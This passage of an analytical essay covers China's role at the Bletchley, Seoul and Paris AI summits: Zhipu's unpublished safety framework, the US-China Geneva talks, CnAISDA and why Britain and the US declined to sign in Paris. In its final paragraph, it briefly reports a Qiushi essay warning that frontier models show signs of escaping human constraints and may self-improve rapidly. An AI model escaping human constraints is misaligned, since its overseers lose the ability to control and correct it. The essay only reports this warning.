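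Zhipu AI, a Beijing company founded in 2019 by Tsinghua University researchers, was the only Chinese signatory of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Tencent attended the summit but did not sign. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* sets out what the 16 signatories promised. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it measured its models' risks, at what point it would consider a risk "intolerable", and how it would keep its models below that point. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the Paris summit in February 2025.

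Zhipu does not appear to have published a framework. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared the frameworks of leading developers and included none from Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on evidence up to June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, again found that the company "has no published framework".

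The institute's panel of seven experts, including Trager, gave Z.ai a D- overall, the fifth-best of nine companies, with a D- for safety frameworks and an F for risk assessment. The reviewers found it more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some useful preparation for incidents. But they thought its rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and they called leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

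The missing framework matters more now than it would have in 2024, because the company's models have become much stronger. In June 2026 it openly released GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged to be probably the most capable openly released model at the time. A developer cannot recall an openly released model if it later discovers an intolerable risk, so it has to set its thresholds before release.

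Other signatories besides Zhipu have fallen short. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts twenty companies that had signed the commitments, including four late joiners, but only twelve with published policies. The Future of Life Institute found that four companies that did publish, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Zhipu's record is therefore poor evidence that Chinese signatories are especially unreliable, though it does show how little the promise meant without enforcement.

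In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China announced that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, had agreed to a domestic set of "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the language similar to that of the Seoul commitments. Both sets of companies promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for security. The Chinese companies also promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Concordia AI noted that the domestic pledges had no timelines, whereas the Seoul signatories had a deadline.

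Sixteen more Chinese companies accepted much of what Zhipu had accepted in Seoul when a Chinese body asked them to. This supports the view that the forum mattered as well as the content, but it is only indirect evidence about the government, which made no commitments in either case.

### The Geneva talks

Beijing also had a forum for discussing AI risk with Washington in Geneva, where talks that Biden and Xi had agreed to the previous November took place on 14 May, a week before the summit. The White House listed six bodies in China's broad delegation, including the foreign and science ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department represented the United States.

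The two sides compared their approaches to AI safety and aired their grievances, but announced no agreement. Concordia AI thought they might have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control, because the director of the US AI Safety Institute took part. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. This commitment was narrow, but more definite than anything China had joined at the summits. The dialogue then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one in May 2026 (Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

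### Specific texts, with and without China

China's decision not to sign at Seoul fits the prediction that it will endorse general texts but not specific ones. However, the wording was not all that had changed in the six months since Bletchley. The allies had set the agenda in a session without China, Chinese developers had gained confidence, and Beijing had opened its own channel to Washington. Any of these changes might have kept China from signing even a vague statement. Separating their effects would require cases in which only one of them differed, and the closest comparisons conflict. The summit on military AI suggests that China avoids specific commitments, while the nuclear agreement suggests that it will accept them when it negotiates directly with the United States.

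The summit also showed that the allies could agree on fairly specific texts without China's signature. It is weaker evidence that they needed to exclude China from the meetings. The leaders met without China, and their Declaration contains very little on severe risks. The ministers met with China present, and 27 countries still agreed to look for thresholds for such risks, perhaps because they didn't need China's consent. At Bletchley Park, Britain had wanted China to sign the Bletchley Declaration, so it had to write a text Beijing would accept.

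So needing China's signature may make a text vaguer than having its delegates in the room does. This is uncertain, because the governments in Seoul also had new safety institutes and an interim scientific report to build on, and might have written a more specific text than the Bletchley Declaration even if they had needed China's agreement.

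## Paris, February 2025: China signs, the United States and Britain do not

France and India co-chaired the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley Park, became part of the theme of trust. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" meant the adoption of AI, and President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about the technology. The summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited its own to about 100 people from 30 countries. France also used the summit to announce more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

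China had agreed to much of this agenda nine months earlier. On 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France, he and Macron issued a joint statement on AI. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) summarised it in English, and Kankanews' *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* gives the full Chinese text, which has ten points. In the sixth, they welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, and China said it was willing to take part in the 2025 summit and its preparation. They also agreed that AI must serve the public interest, that poorer countries needed help to build AI capacity, and that governments should protect linguistic diversity and prepare for changes to work. They wanted to build on the work of the United Nations.

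All of these points reappeared in the Paris statement. It is not clear whether China helped to draft that text, but it had little reason to be surprised by it. Xi had met Macron only sixteen days before China declined to sign the Ministerial Statement in Seoul, so Beijing had evidently not lost interest in the summits themselves.

### A vice premier in place of a vice minister

China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris, after sending a vice minister to Bletchley Park. Zhang was also one of the 24 members of the Communist Party's Politburo. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *President Xi Jinping’s Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) that he would also be Xi's special representative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* called this a "significant elevation in diplomatic engagement", and China Daily (2025) presented it as a sign of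 the importance China attached to AI governance.

China probably sent a more senior official partly because of the kind of meeting it was. France had invited heads of state and government, and Zhang stood among them in the official photograph, whereas Britain had kept Wu out of its leaders' session. Zhang also met Macron on the first day to discuss relations between the two countries. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", its policy of not depending on other powers. Zhang's rank therefore probably reflected the value China placed on France as well as on AI.

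Zhang spoke on 10 February. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that he described AI as a driving force of a new industrial revolution and said China had always taken part in AI governance with a "highly responsible attitude". He cited Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and asked other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate more closely on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He said China was willing to work with others to "safeguard security" and invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

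Xinhua's summary mentions no particular danger from AI. Ding Xuexiang, who outranked Zhang as one of China's top seven leaders, had been blunter three weeks earlier at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He called unchecked competition over AI a "gray rhino", a highly probable but neglected danger. Concordia AI reports that he also compared safety to the brakes of a car, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. Chinese leaders were therefore willing to talk about risk in early 2025, but Zhang seems to have fitted his speech to the French agenda.

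### Fu Ying and the China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese experts talked about safety in more detail at the side events. On 10 February Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs now at Tsinghua University, joined a panel organised by the Tony Blair Institute. Bengio, who had led the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, was also on the panel. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) records her saying that Chinese researchers were "broadly aligned" with their foreign colleagues on AI safety. She argued that open-source release helps people find and fix weaknesses. Bengio agreed that it makes problems easier to identify, but warned that bad actors could misuse open models. Fu blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation".

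When someone asked why China had no AI safety institute, Fu answered that it now had an equivalent. This was the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which made its public debut at an official side event of the summit. The organisers of the side events listed it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*

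That label is generous, because the British and American institutes are government bodies that test models, while CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations. Its founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Lab and two think tanks attached to the industry ministry. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, calls it a "loose network" with no secretariat or executive body.

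Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest account of the association in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, based on dozens of interviews. They found that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not appear set up to test models, although several of its members test them. They considered its claim to have government support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They thought the government backed it mostly because it wanted a part in international discussions, whereas the experts who built it seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks.

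The launch gave China a body to send to meetings of safety institutes, which it had lacked at Seoul, but it did not mean that the other institutes would admit that body. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation saw the institutes' network as a way to set testing standards without China.

### What the Paris statement contains

Press reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official list, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has 60 names: 58 countries (including China and the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has the same 60. Some of the disagreement may come from a longer list in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which adds organisations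 such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face, omits Cambodia and counts Estonia twice.

In their statement, the governments in Paris gave safety one short paragraph out of six. They commended the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". They included no warning of catastrophic harm like the one in the Bletchley Declaration, and did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. They also dropped risk thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on them ready by this summit.

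France moved safety down the agenda, and China had accepted the stronger wording in 2023, so China's presence is a poor explanation for this retreat. CSIS reports that many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley Park were disappointed. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

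However, China got much more on development and inclusion from the Paris statement than from the Bletchley Declaration. On 7 February, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian had said China hoped to use the summit to build consensus and promote the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. CGTN (2025) reported that he also invited countries to the World AI Conference, China's annual event in Shanghai. The table compares these aims, and those of the Global AI Governance Initiative, with the text of the Paris statement.

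| China's stated aim | Paris statement |
|---|---|
| Help developing countries to build and govern AI | Narrow inequalities and assist developing countries in building AI capacity |
| Open-source AI | A focus on "open AI models" that comply with national frameworks |
| Governance through the United Nations | Renewed commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, as set out in the Global Digital Compact |
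| Foreign participation in the World AI Conference | The 2025 conference included among the next "AI milestones" |
| An end to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | "Avoiding market concentration", but nothing on export controls |
| An equal right for every country to develop AI | No equivalent |

The overlap does not show that China shaped the text. India, Brazil and the African signatories also wanted help with capacity, and France has an interest in open models because its leading developer, Mistral AI, releases them. The phrase about market concentration fits European worries about large technology companies at least as well as it fits China's complaint about American chips. China also accepted language on human rights and gender equality, and a list of existing international work on AI that includes the G7 and the OECD but not China's own Initiative.

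### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The British government said it "agreed with much" of the statement but felt that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Downing Street added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Five months later Twycross (2025), a culture minister, gave nearly the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and neither account mentions China.

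Some observers doubted this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. The philosopher John Tasioulas said in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that he suspected Britain was partly aligning itself with the United States. Downing Street denied this, and Keir Starmer's spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*.

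Within days of refusing to sign, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is at least consistent with the security argument. But Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open opportunities to work with American partners.

The Law Gazette noted that the United States declined to give its reasons. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best public evidence of the American position is Vice President JD Vance's speech of 11 February, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".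 He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, criticised European rules on online content and privacy, and promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in America with American-designed chips.

Vance then said that some authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the administration would stop such efforts. He told "our international friends" that working with these regimes "never pays off in the long-term" and meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure. He named no country in this passage, but his examples were subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment, and journalists took him to mean China. DW connected the warning with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose free reasoning model had helped cut Nvidia's share price by 17%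 the month before.

There is little evidence that Washington refused to sign because Beijing was signing. Vance warned countries against buying Chinese technology, which is different from signing the same declaration as China, and his objections to regulation and to the priority of safety would have applied without China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offers somewhat better evidence. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the plan criticised international governance efforts for "burdensome regulations", for cultural agendas at odds with American values, and for growing Chinese influence. China may therefore have added to Washington's distrust of such texts, but it was one of several objections.

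The case is weaker still for Britain. It had worked hard to get China to join the Bletchley Declaration, though under a different government, and it did not mention China in any of its 2025 explanations for not signing. China may have mattered indirectly, since a statement meant for China as well as the allies was an unlikely place for frank language on national security. But the statement was also meant for 57 other countries, and France had never made national security one of its themes.

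### Two readings of China's signature

The simplest explanation for China's signature is that it agreed with the text. It had advocated UN-based governance and help for developing countries since 2023, and CSIS found China's position broadly consistent from Bletchley Park to Paris and the UN General Assembly. In November 2025, the Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), written for a UN commission on science and technology, still included the text of the Global AI Governance Initiative.

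A more sceptical reading is that China signed because the statement required nothing of it and signing made Washington look bad. The statement sets no tests, limits or deadlines. Its most concrete project is a platform to support AI in the public interest, and China is not among the nine founding members, which include France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The state press was quick to use the American refusal. *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025) reported on 14 February that with the United States missing from the pledge, China's own Initiative had "greater relevance". CSIS thinks the Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and win influence as the United States withdraws.

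The contrast with Washington was probably more a benefit than a motive for China. Xi had said in May 2024, six months before Americans elected Trump, that he was willing to take part. Geopolitechs found the Chinese government delegation "quite low-key". Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some Chinese attendees, who had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed on AI safety. Some hoped the split would lead China and Europe to cooperate more closely, but most were sceptical.

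It is harder to dismiss the point that China gave up little by signing. Across the three summits, it signed only when it had nothing to give up, though this is compatible with sincere support for this kind of governance. Its diplomats have been more combative elsewhere. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to the American chip controls. China's support for global governance therefore includes opposition to those controls, even when it signs a text that leaves them out.

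### After Paris

Chinese policy changed in the weeks after the summit, though probably not because of it. A new national emergency plan listed AI among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and cyberattacks, and the Politburo discussed AI safety as a matter of public security. Concordia AI traces both steps to a party decision of July 2024. The summits more plausibly contributed to the creation of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese experts wanted a counterpart after Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley Park. If so, contact with foreign institutions influenced them, and that did not require China to sign anything. By June 2025 CnAISDA had not led to rigorous safety testing of Chinese frontier models.

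The Paris signatories followed through on the UN dialogue and scientific panel, which the General Assembly approved by consensus in August 2025. But they had already promised both in the Global Digital Compact, so the Paris statement added little. In September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the Security Council, while China supported the UN's plans. Yet in February 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration of the New Delhi summit, another general and voluntary text. This is further evidence that China's signature alone had not kept the United States from signing in Paris. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to their new AI dialogue.

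In November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that neither China nor the United States had signed. With so few signatories, China's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to testing. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay went well beyond the declarations China had signed, but it does not commit the government to act.
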